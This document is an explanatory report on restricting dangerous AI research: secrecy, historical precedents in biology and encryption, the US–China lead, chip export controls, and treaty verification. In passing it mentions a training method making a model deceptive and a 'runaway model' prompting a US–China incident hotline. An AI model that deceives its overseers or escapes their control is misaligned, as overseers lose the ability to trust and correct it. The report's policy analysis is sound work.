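Developers now withhold much more, often for commercial reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it kept the model's size, training data and training method secret, citing both competition and safety. Commercial secrecy slows imitators, but it protects valuable findings, not necessarily dangerous ones. A company will hide a cheaper way to train a customer service model, but it might publish a hazardous biology result that it can't sell.

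In 2026, developers began giving vetted defenders early access to models with strong hacking skills, as Anthropic did with Mythos. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that open-weight models are now too close to the frontier for anyone to confine such skills to benign users. But even a head start of a few months can be useful if defenders fix enough vulnerabilities in that time.

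Suppose a new model finds 5,000 serious flaws and programmers can repair 600 a month. If attackers get a comparable open-weight model six months later, programmers will have repaired 3,600 flaws and 1,400 will remain. If attackers get one after three months, 3,200 will remain. Doubling the number of repairs a month would make up for losing those three months, so a government could pay for more programmers if it can't keep the model's capabilities from spreading.

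### The least cautious holder decides

When several groups hold the same dangerous finding, any one of them can publish it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises even if every group means well, because the group that most underestimates the danger decides for everyone.

Suppose publishing a method would do more harm than good, and each group has a 10% chance of misjudging this. If n groups decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

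1 − 0.9ⁿ

If each group decides alone, the chance that at least one publishes is 10% for one group, 41% for five and 88% for twenty. If the five groups instead followed a majority vote, the chance of publication would fall below 1%. Adding groups raises the risk less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Giving every group a veto would create the opposite problem. If publication would do more good than harm and each of five groups had a 10% chance of misjudging that, there would be a 41% chance that at least one blocked it.

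Researchers often defend publication by arguing that someone else will soon publish the same finding. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument, because every group could use it to excuse itself. They suggest researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Groups could also consult one another before publishing, if they know who else has the finding.

The curse is especially serious for open weights, because a single release is enough. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes the nonprofit SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model. The model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received. Other developers' safeguards offer little protection against someone who can download such a model.

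### How secrecy affects the other tools

Secrecy can give a leading developer time to be careful. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and slows to half speed while its rivals continue at full speed. They catch up after six months. If secrecy had given the leader a six-month lead, it could have gone at half speed for a year before they caught up. Catching up would take longer if the rivals relied on copying the leader, because they would have less to copy as they got closer.

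Secrecy can also make limits on compute last longer. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, capping a developer at a tenth of its usual compute delays it by only about two years. If secrecy kept half of that progress (measured on a logarithmic scale) from reaching the developer, the delay would be about four years. Secrecy would prolong the effect of chip export controls in the same way.

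But secret methods can leave regulators with outdated information. If a developer secretly learns to train a dangerous model with a quarter of the usual compute, the model may fall below a compute threshold that officials based on published methods. Rivals also find it harder to keep holding back when they can't see one another's progress. Independent safety researchers may have to rely on open-weight models and miss behaviour that appears first in stronger ones.

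Companies that keep findings from one another may also repeat dangerous experiments. If five companies each run an experiment with a 1% chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is 4.9%. If the first company shared its results and the others then skipped the experiment, the chance would stay at 1%. Sharing could still increase the danger if it let all five move on sooner to riskier experiments.

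Developers can avoid some of this conflict by sharing warnings about a technique without instructions for using it. A lab could tell its rivals that a training method made a model deceptive without explaining how to make the model more capable. Regulators and outside evaluators need more detail, but each additional person who knows the details could leak them. An evaluator could often limit this risk by measuring how much a new method improves a model's hacking skills without learning enough to reproduce the method.

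## What happened when governments restricted research in other fields?

Limits on AI research are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, but governments have restricted other sciences for longer. They have withheld money from research on human embryos, vetted the scientists who handle dangerous germs, and treated encryption software as a weapon. The embryo and germ rules provide better evidence than the more famous cases because researchers have counted the papers that followed them, while the history of the famous cases often comes from participants. Counts of papers can show how much research a rule stopped and where it went, but they are much less useful for judging whether the rule made anyone safer.

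### Stem cells: a limit on federal money

In 1998, James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them meant destroying an embryo. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research on existing cell lines (cultures that keep renewing themselves), but not for creating new lines or studying them. Scientists could still do both with private or state money if they kept the work physically separate from anything the federal government paid for.

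*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counted the later papers that cited 16 important early papers on stem cells, separating American authors from foreign ones. Because the American share might have fallen anyway as other countries invested more in science, the study compared it with the American share of follow-on work in RNA interference, a method of switching genes off. That field also took off in the United States in 1998 and seemed about as important, but no new policy affected it. The two fields used such different methods that laboratories couldn't easily move between them.

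By this comparison, American follow-on research was 51% lower than expected in 2001, 59% lower in 2002 and 2003, and 29% lower from 2004 to 2007. In 2007 taken alone, the gap was no longer statistically detectable. Papers take six months to a year to appear, so an announcement in August 2001 can't explain most of that year's drop. Furman and colleagues point to the uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration stopped processing grant applications for this work. Scientists seem to have cut back on this research before they knew what the rule would be.

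The richest universities recovered best. At the top 25 American universities, follow-on research fell by about 33% on average but had almost caught up soon after 2003. At other American institutions, it fell by 46% and didn't fully recover. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004, raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept separate laboratories for work that federal money couldn't support. American scientists also worked with foreign partners, and their joint papers fell only in 2001.

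*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant effect on the total amount of American research. Scientists in the United States contributed to 34% of the 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Vakili and colleagues also found an early lag. Only 42 papers appeared in the field's first five years, so the lag hardly affects an average for the whole period.

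The policy reduced the research it targeted. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Moon and Cho, which found that American research on creating new cell lines fell by about 6% relative to American work in the field overall. Countries with permissive rules did more of it. Several people in the field in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that American reluctance had given them an opportunity. If the aim was to keep federal money out of embryo destruction, the policy worked, but it probably didn't prevent much of the destruction worldwide.

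Stricter laws were associated with a much larger effect. Ten countries with restrictive rules, including Germany, Italy and Japan, produced 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 25% of those on RNA interference and 28% of those on other stem cell research. Most of these countries banned at least some embryonic work, regardless of who funded it. Public opposition might have discouraged their scientists even without a ban, so the laws may not explain the whole gap. Still, a funding limit looks like a weak way to restrain anyone with other sources of money, including frontier AI developers.

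### Dangerous pathogens: more rules and more money

In 1995, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists used a fake letterhead to order plague bacteria by post. No law forbade him to have them. In *Pathogen Security*, Morse (2015) describes the rules that followed, which he helped to design. From 1997, laboratories had to register before they sent or received "select agents", the pathogens and toxins listed as especially dangerous. After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, Congress extended registration to every laboratory that possessed a select agent and required the government to vet everyone with access. By the end of 2012, more than 13,000 people at over 400 facilities had approval.

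Dias and co-authors compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 in a 2010 study that Morse summarises. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that isn't on the list.

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

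Since costs rose for the control too, the extra increase was about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. Morse doubts that the rules explain the whole increase. The study didn't account for the price of animal experiments or for changes in the kind of research, and universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. The government was also spending far more on biodefence, and a sudden large increase in funding usually pays for some weaker projects.

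The rules caused delays. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that getting clearance for her laboratory took about a month in 1998, but six to nine months for newcomers by 2010. She had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany. Elizabeth Casman, one of Dias's co-authors, told Grant that collaboration with foreign scientists had suffered in both fields, but the study found a decline only for anthrax.

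Even so, the total amount of research on both pathogens grew, because the new funding had a larger effect than the new rules. The number of papers increased, more institutions took part, and new scientists entered the field, though many soon left.

It is hard to tell whether the danger fell. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories reported no thefts and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments, but nobody knows how many thefts there would have been without the rules. Someone with training can isolate many of the listed pathogens from nature. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that the rules cover whole viral genomes but not shorter pieces of concern. The anthrax in the 2001 letters presumably came from a federal laboratory, so the greatest danger may be an insider. The growth in research gave more insiders access. A government that tightened security at AI laboratories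 while paying for much more research into dangerous capabilities might get a similar result.

### Recombinant DNA: a pause that scientists chose

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other joined genes from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The scientists feared that these experiments might create new diseases.

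Many researchers protested, but Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* both report that everyone complied with the pause. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975, participants at a conference at Asilomar in California decided that the research could resume under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health then made its guidelines a condition of funding, and private companies followed them voluntarily, according to Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*.

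The 1974 pause held back all the competitors at once, but Berg's group at Stanford had earlier lost its lead by stopping alone. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, gave up an experiment with a tumour virus that might have made her the first person to clone a gene. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hallway, and Herbert Boyer did so first, in 1973, using bacterial DNA instead. Cohen began patenting the method a month before the publication of the 1974 letter, which he and Boyer signed.

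But "everyone" included only people whose work other scientists could see. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that three Soviet scientists at the conference hid their connection to a secret biological weapons effort that planned to use the new techniques.

The feared accidents never happened. Berg writes that researchers have since done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. By December 1978, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, revised NIH guidelines suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. The pause shows that scientists can stop for a few months and that regulators can loosen rules as they learn. It isn't evidence that pauses prevent disasters, because there was probably no disaster to prevent. Berg doubts that the same approach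 would work where people have a strong financial interest or deep moral disagreements.

### Gain-of-function research: a boundary that kept moving

The gain-of-function experiments that worry regulators make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. In January 2012, influenza researchers agreed to suspend experiments on how bird flu might spread between mammals. They had planned to stop for 60 days but waited about a year to resume.

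In October 2014, the US government stopped funding experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals through the air. The pause initially halted 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted 10 of them. Some scientists argued that the pause had also halted work needed for vaccines and treatments. In December 2017, the government lifted the pause and began to review such proposals case by case.

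In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials wrote a stricter policy. The order also ended American funding for such work in China and other countries of concern. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. Unlike the 2014 pause, the order covers any infectious agent or toxin and lists seven worrying outcomes, including resistance to treatment. It also calls for a plan for research the government doesn't fund.

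The 2014 pause applied only to research funded by the US government and stopped fewer than two dozen projects. It is unclear how many scientists moved their work elsewhere or how the pause affected the risk of a pandemic. The wider definition closes some loopholes but also makes it harder for a scientist who studies drug resistance to know whether the rule applies.

### Encryption: a limit that the market overran

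The export rules that Daniel Bernstein challenged in court required American companies to get a licence to sell strong encryption abroad. In the 1990s, these companies often sold foreign customers a weaker version with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995, a French student used borrowed computers to break one of these keys in eight days.

Strong encryption spread anyway. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP, which soon reached other countries over the internet. Supporters later printed its code in books, which they could legally export. By 1999, companies in 35 other countries were selling about 800 encryption products. Banks and online shops needed encryption, and American software companies were losing sales to foreign rivals. Bernstein's lawsuit had also put the restrictions in legal doubt, and the government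 dropped most of them in 2000.

Export controls probably delayed the everyday use of strong encryption, and that delay would have helped American intelligence agencies. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still supported the weaker encryption that the controls had required for exports, and that an attacker could trick a modern browser into using it.

### Heritable genome editing: a norm that one scientist broke

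Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in ways the resulting person can pass on to their children. After the editing tool CRISPR made such changes much easier, scientists called for a ban on some uses and then held a larger conference. *Trust in Science* compares this sequence to the one in 1974 and 1975. Many countries prohibit the practice, and since 2015 Congress has barred American drug regulators from considering applications for trials of it.

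In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. He had worked in secret, although several American scientists knew of his plans and did not warn the public. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China later made it a specific crime to implant edited embryos.

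The norm didn't protect the children, but it seems to have deterred imitators. In the five years after He Jiankui's announcement, no other scientist announced the birth of a gene-edited child. Reputable clinics also had little to gain and much to lose, which helped. That may be changing. In 2025, a San Francisco company called Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

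### Which conditions make a restriction work?

Restrictions seem to hold better when few people can supply what is restricted, outsiders can see the activity, few customers want it, researchers support the limit, and its scope is clear. The table gives rough judgments for the six cases and for two possible targets in AI.

| Restriction | Few suppliers | Visible activity | Weak commercial demand | Support from researchers | Clear boundary |
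|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryonic stem cells | At first | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Dangerous pathogens | Partly | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Partly | At first | Mostly | Yes |
| Gain-of-function research | Yes | If publicly funded | Yes | Divided | Disputed |
| Encryption | No | No | No | No | Mostly |
| Heritable genome editing | No | No | So far | Yes | Yes |
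| Large AI training runs | Yes | Mostly | No | Divided | If the law counts compute |
| Research on AI algorithms | No | No | No | Divided | No |

Large training runs are fairly easy to detect and restrict, because they need huge data centres that few companies can afford. Algorithms look much more like encryption, since anyone who has the code can copy it.

The biggest difference between AI and the fields where restrictions held is commercial demand. In 1974, hardly anyone was making money from recombinant DNA, and academics paused some of that research for seven months. Anthropic now spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing, and its investors expect a return. A similar pause would be much harder to sustain among companies spending that much.

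Professional support for limits on AI is stronger than it was for limits on encryption or stem cells, as the July 2026 letter on pacing from AI employees showed. But that letter asked only for the means to slow down later, whereas the 1974 letter asked for specific experiments to stop immediately. Support may shrink when a proposal names the work that has to stop.

A clear boundary makes a rule easier to follow, but not necessarily effective. In 2001, the US government limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed on August 9 of that year. Anyone could check whether a line met that date, and Harvard complied by building separate laboratories for privately funded work on newer lines. A compute threshold for AI is also clear, but developers can work around it.

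These comparisons support restricting narrow areas of research. A ban on training models with data about how mutations make viruses more contagious, for example, would affect few products and might win support from biologists. Officials could list the forbidden datasets. Inspectors would still struggle to find a small model trained in secret, so controlling access to the data would matter more than monitoring chips.

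### Why famous cases can mislead

People remember restrictions that caused disputes. A rule that scientists quietly accepted may have worked better than any of these, but it would have left few court cases or angry letters. If a restriction stopped a field before it began, there may be no papers to count. Secret violations are also missing from the record, and the Soviet weapons programme shows how serious they can be.

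A limit that prevents a disaster can also look like an overreaction, because critics can say there was never any danger, and with recombinant DNA they were probably right. The people who recount these cases may have a stake in how they are judged, as Berg did with Asilomar.

Six cases are also too few to separate the effects of five conditions. Restrictions on encryption faced many suppliers, strong demand and hostile researchers, so we can't tell from their failure which of these mattered most. Five of the six cases come from biology, where an experiment usually takes longer than copying a file. A fairer test would start with a complete list, such as every research restriction that Congress attached to a budget over several decades, and track what happened to each one, including the forgotten ones.

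## Does restraint in one country hand the lead to another?

The United States can slow its own developers, but it has no authority over DeepSeek, Moonshot or any other Chinese lab. Opponents of a unilateral slowdown argue that it can last only as long as the American lead, after which the United States must speed up or fall behind. They add that some of the research would move abroad. Both objections depend on how large the lead is and where it comes from.

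### How large is the American lead?

Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability score, then measures how long Chinese models take to match American ones. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, used its own tests and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April (CAISI, 2026).

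In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to upset these estimates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model ranked above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a popular ranking of text models. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months, although the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind on another index.

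Some reports give the gap in points instead of months. Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. When both models score close to the maximum on a test, a difference of a few points can represent many months of progress.

### What happens to the gap if the leader slows down?

If the United States halted AI development, China could take more than seven months to close a seven-month gap. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through channels such as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. If American progress stopped, China would soon have less left to copy.

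The AI Futures Project puts the raw lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted United States. *Agreements Have a Clock* works out what that estimate implies. Suppose a follower advances by a fixed amount each month through its own research, and also closes a fixed share of the gap by copying. Let u be the ratio of copying to its own research when the leader stops. Then

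time to catch up ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

With no copying, the ratio is 1, so a six-month lead lasts six months. For a six-month lead to last 12 months, u must be about 3.9, meaning copying supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. Nobody has measured this share. Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's one-year estimate, so it isn't independent evidence for that estimate. If more of Chinese labs' progress comes from their own work, the United States has less time.

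Slowing research puts a country's lead at less risk than stopping it. In the same model, a leader that continues research at about 13% of full speed is never overtaken, although its lead shrinks.

The risk also depends on which rule a country chooses. If both countries race in Gan's scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 80%. American compute floors of 5% for capability research and 25% for safety cut it to 41%. A risk ceiling raises it to 97%, and a rule that keeps new models out of research raises it to 87%, even though both rules make American development safer on its own. They slow the United States most in the late stages, so a reckless rival has time to catch up when models are already very capable. The late slowdown is therefore a drawback in this scenario, though the AI Futures Project likes risk ceilings partly because they save the extra time for the late stages. The figures assume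 that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes, for example because it can then protect the rest of the world.

Slowing down might even widen the leading country's lead. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out foreign governments' hackers, so China could steal a superhuman model soon after an American company trains one. A country that used the delay to improve security would have fewer models to steal, and they would be better protected.

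### Would the research move abroad?

Many of the people who do this research could leave. In 2022, the think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. A law that closed their projects would give some of them a reason to return to China, and those who left would take their knowledge with them.

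The stem cell restrictions mainly shifted one narrow kind of work abroad, which suggests that most researchers would stay. AI researchers have another reason to stay, which is their need for chips. A 2025 survey of AI supercomputers covered perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's total and found that about 75% of the computing power it covered was in the United States and 15% was in China. Someone who left an American lab whose work had been slowed might have less computing power at the new job, unless it was in a country that could buy American chips freely.

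Companies could relocate more easily than individuals by building data centres in a friendly third country. The United States could respond by attaching the same speed limit to its chip exports, or by applying the limit to American companies wherever they operate. Small teams that work on algorithms with few chips would be much harder to track.

### Chip controls as a way to slow a rival

Since 2022, the United States has tried to slow Chinese AI directly by restricting China's access to chips. An American company such as Nvidia designs a chip, and TSMC in Taiwan makes it with machines from ASML and others. Another company supplies fast memory, and server makers assemble the chips into racks. A data centre then links thousands of chips for a training run. American technology is involved at nearly every step, so Washington claims authority over many chips that never pass through the United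 States.

| Date | American rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | China needs a licence for chips that exceed limits on both computing speed and the speed of connections between chips, and for advanced chipmaking equipment | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, which compute fast but have slower connections |
| October 2023 | The connection test goes, and the limits on computing performance tighten | Nvidia sells the H20, which is weak at training but good at inference |
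| December 2024 | The controls extend to high-bandwidth memory | Chinese chipmakers draw on stockpiles |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence | By August, the government allows sales in return for 15% of the revenue |
| January 2026 | The much stronger H200 becomes eligible for case-by-case approval, after President Trump asks for 25% of the revenue | Beijing hesitates to let Chinese companies buy it |

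The H200 has more than six times the H20's computing speed, so the last change gave up much of what the earlier rules had protected. In late November 2026, Ahmed still listed the controls, along with a crackdown on distillation, among the pressures on Chinese labs.

Smuggling weakens the controls further. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that recent news of smuggling and loopholes suggested leaks of "vast quantities" of advanced American technology. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls rely on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, but give them no way to do so. The original rules also didn't stop a Chinese company from renting restricted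 chips in another country.

Even so, Chinese developers have felt the shortage. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but "bans on shipments of advanced chips". In May 2025, a Tencent cloud executive called limited computing resources the most severe problem. Both executives might have hoped to persuade Washington to relax the rules, though they had no obvious reason to reveal their companies' weakness to customers.

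The controls' effect on the progress of Chinese models is harder to measure. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first rules, so it can't show how the gap would have developed without them. A steady gap could mean that the controls kept China from catching up, or that they made little difference.

Chip scarcity changed what some Chinese engineers worked on. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips whose connections were slowed because of the 2022 rule. To compensate, its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processors on each chip for moving data and scheduled that work to run during the calculations. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, also credits efficiency for the narrowing gap, although American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of training on American models.

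But American labs want efficient methods too, and DeepSeek might have developed most of its own even without export controls. Efficient methods haven't removed the disadvantage either. According to CSIS, Liang has said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results.

The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips, which are otherwise harder to sell because Nvidia's software is better. Progress has been uneven. In 2025, DeepSeek reportedly failed to train a model on Huawei's chips and went back to training on Nvidia's. If Chinese chips improve, the United States will lose influence over Chinese labs, and inspectors under any future treaty will have more factories to monitor.

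Protecting secrets may give a government more time to slow down than restricting chips would. In Gan's scenario, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Cutting its own research speed by a quarter extends that to 13.5 months, while halving the rate at which it copies the leader extends it to 14.9. The comparison doesn't include the cost of each measure.

### A treaty based on training limits

Chip controls and security can provide months of extra time, but an agreement that binds both countries could provide years. Barnett (2026) asks in *The Closing Window* whether governments will still be able to make such an agreement when they want one. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt, and the paper starts from a treaty that MIRI researchers drafted in 2025.

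Under the draft, countries would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, well below what frontier models use. They would move every cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, into data centres that inspectors monitor. They would track new chips from the factory to ensure that only these data centres received them. They would also restrict research that undermined the limits. People could keep using existing models.

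The treaty targets the training of models because training is much easier to detect than use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run the trained model. A country also could not prove that it had deleted a dangerous model, because ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines and the weights of even the largest open models, at about a terabyte, fit on a portable drive.

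Better algorithms are the hardest problem for the treaty. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. At the slow rate, a developer could train one under the treaty's limit in about four years, and in under six years an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could train one with a year of computing. At the fast rate, the waits would be about 13 and 18 months. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, and eventually a single consumer graphics card might be enough to train such a model.

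The treaty therefore has to slow research as well as limit chips. Barnett suggests regular interviews with researchers, since few people can advance frontier AI research and a government would find it hard to recruit them secretly. The interviews would stop working if AI models could do the research themselves.

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan would make AI research public so that each country could see what the other was learning. A commenter on the announcement objects that researchers would then spread the discoveries that make compute limits useless, and wants officials from both countries to oversee secret research instead. Another commenter replies that both governments would then know any dangerous method and could use it in secret. Public research makes it easier to notice a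 government cheating, but it also gives more people the means to cheat.

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option of restraint, and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse. Three involve creating or releasing dangerous models, and the others are better algorithms and new kinds of AI that need much less compute. Barnett doesn't estimate when any of this will happen, and acknowledges that nobody knows where the points of no return are. That uncertainty could justify acting at almost any time, so the case for acting now depends partly on how great a burden the measures would impose. Barnett's proposals are fairly unburdensome compared with a halt. They include locating existing chips, fitting new ones with location trackers, and renting chips to small buyers through cloud companies instead of selling them.

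### Can either side check?

Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. Cloud companies' billing records are available now, but they don't cover a government's own data centres. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, although nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to hide the training. Electricity use alone can reveal a large data centre but can't show whether it is training a model or simulating the weather.

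Meters built into chips would give better evidence. Designing them would take 18 months to four years, and getting them into enough chips would take about four more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) studies this kind of enforcement for specialised AI chips. It leaves consumer graphics cards for later research, though inspectors would have to worry about those cards if algorithms kept improving.

Until the technology is ready, countries could switch chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm that they had no power. This is simple to check, but countries would lose the income from existing models. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under their START treaties on nuclear arms despite deep distrust. But those inspections covered missiles and bombers, which can't be copied onto a drive as AI models can.

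### How long could an agreement last?

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries pause capability research and continue safety research. One is six months ahead, and the other would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated. Their capabilities stay fixed during the pause, but both keep buying chips. If the lagging country cheats later, it has more compute and catches up faster, which leaves the leader less time to notice and respond.

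Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 for cheating successfully. A country that is caught in time gets 1.0, because the other starts racing again. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay when

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p)

This requires p to be at least 32%. Inspectors with less time need a higher monthly rate of detection to reach that threshold, and better monitoring costs more. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it won't spend more than that on monitoring.

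| Month of the pause | Time for a cheater to catch up | Detection rate needed per month | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement lasts until month 18.9, after which monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth and both countries would rather race. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. All of these periods are shorter than the five-year pause that Plan A calls for.

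A follower catches up sooner the closer its compute is to the leader's. With equal compute, it would catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for any agreement to work at the basic monitoring cost. Chip controls could therefore make a treaty easier to keep by preserving the compute gap, even if they make China less willing to sign one.

The dates depend heavily on invented payoffs, and no evidence shows how much governments value control over AI. If the game uses the scenario's own risks instead, an agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that a country wouldn't carry out its threat to restart, so the threat deters nobody.

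The model's standard of success is also low. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a cheater still goes undetected about two times in three. Detecting cheating nine times out of ten from the start would cost about three and a half times what cooperation is worth in the model.

The benefit of a pause depends on whether the danger ends when the first country finishes development. If it does, a two-year joint pause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the second country continues its own dangerous development, the risk is 79% even with the pause.

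### Diplomacy in 2026

ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that both the United States and China had expressed concern about AI's risks. That year's diplomacy included a US–China hotline for AI incidents. A warning could keep one government from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack, but the hotline doesn't limit which models either country trains.

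On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight.

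Neither initiative includes inspections of data centres or limits on training. Shared incident reports could still help prepare for such measures, since each country would learn whether the other reports its failures honestly.

### Halt, pace or race?

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to halt frontier AI development worldwide. They want governments to eventually use it, in a halt that could last decades. They compare this plan with an American national project, light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI. They judge that only the halt keeps the risks of war and loss of control both low, but concede that it would be difficult to achieve and would delay AI's benefits.

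Amodei and the AI Futures Project favour pacing AI development, and neither would wait for China to agree. The AI Futures Project thinks that China might follow, and that American developers could speed up again if China came close to overtaking them. Speeding up again works only if officials can tell that China is catching up, which is difficult when companies keep their best models internal.

Some people put winning first, including Feith, who says America must win the AI race with China. People who favour speed can argue that a larger lead now would let the United States be careful later. That argument depends on keeping the lead once the models become dangerous, which is hard if rivals can steal the weights. A government might also be reluctant to stop racing while ahead.

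Anthropic combines parts of these positions. Its chief executive calls for pacing, and the company wants tighter chip controls, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies, so that democracies have a commanding lead by 2028. A larger lead would give the United States more room to slow down, but Beijing may see the policy as an attempt to dominate, which would make a treaty harder to negotiate. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the belief behind much of American policy, that whoever reaches AGI first wins. If Chinese leaders share that belief, they have little reason to accept a pause that keeps them in second place, unless they fear losing control of AI more than losing the race.
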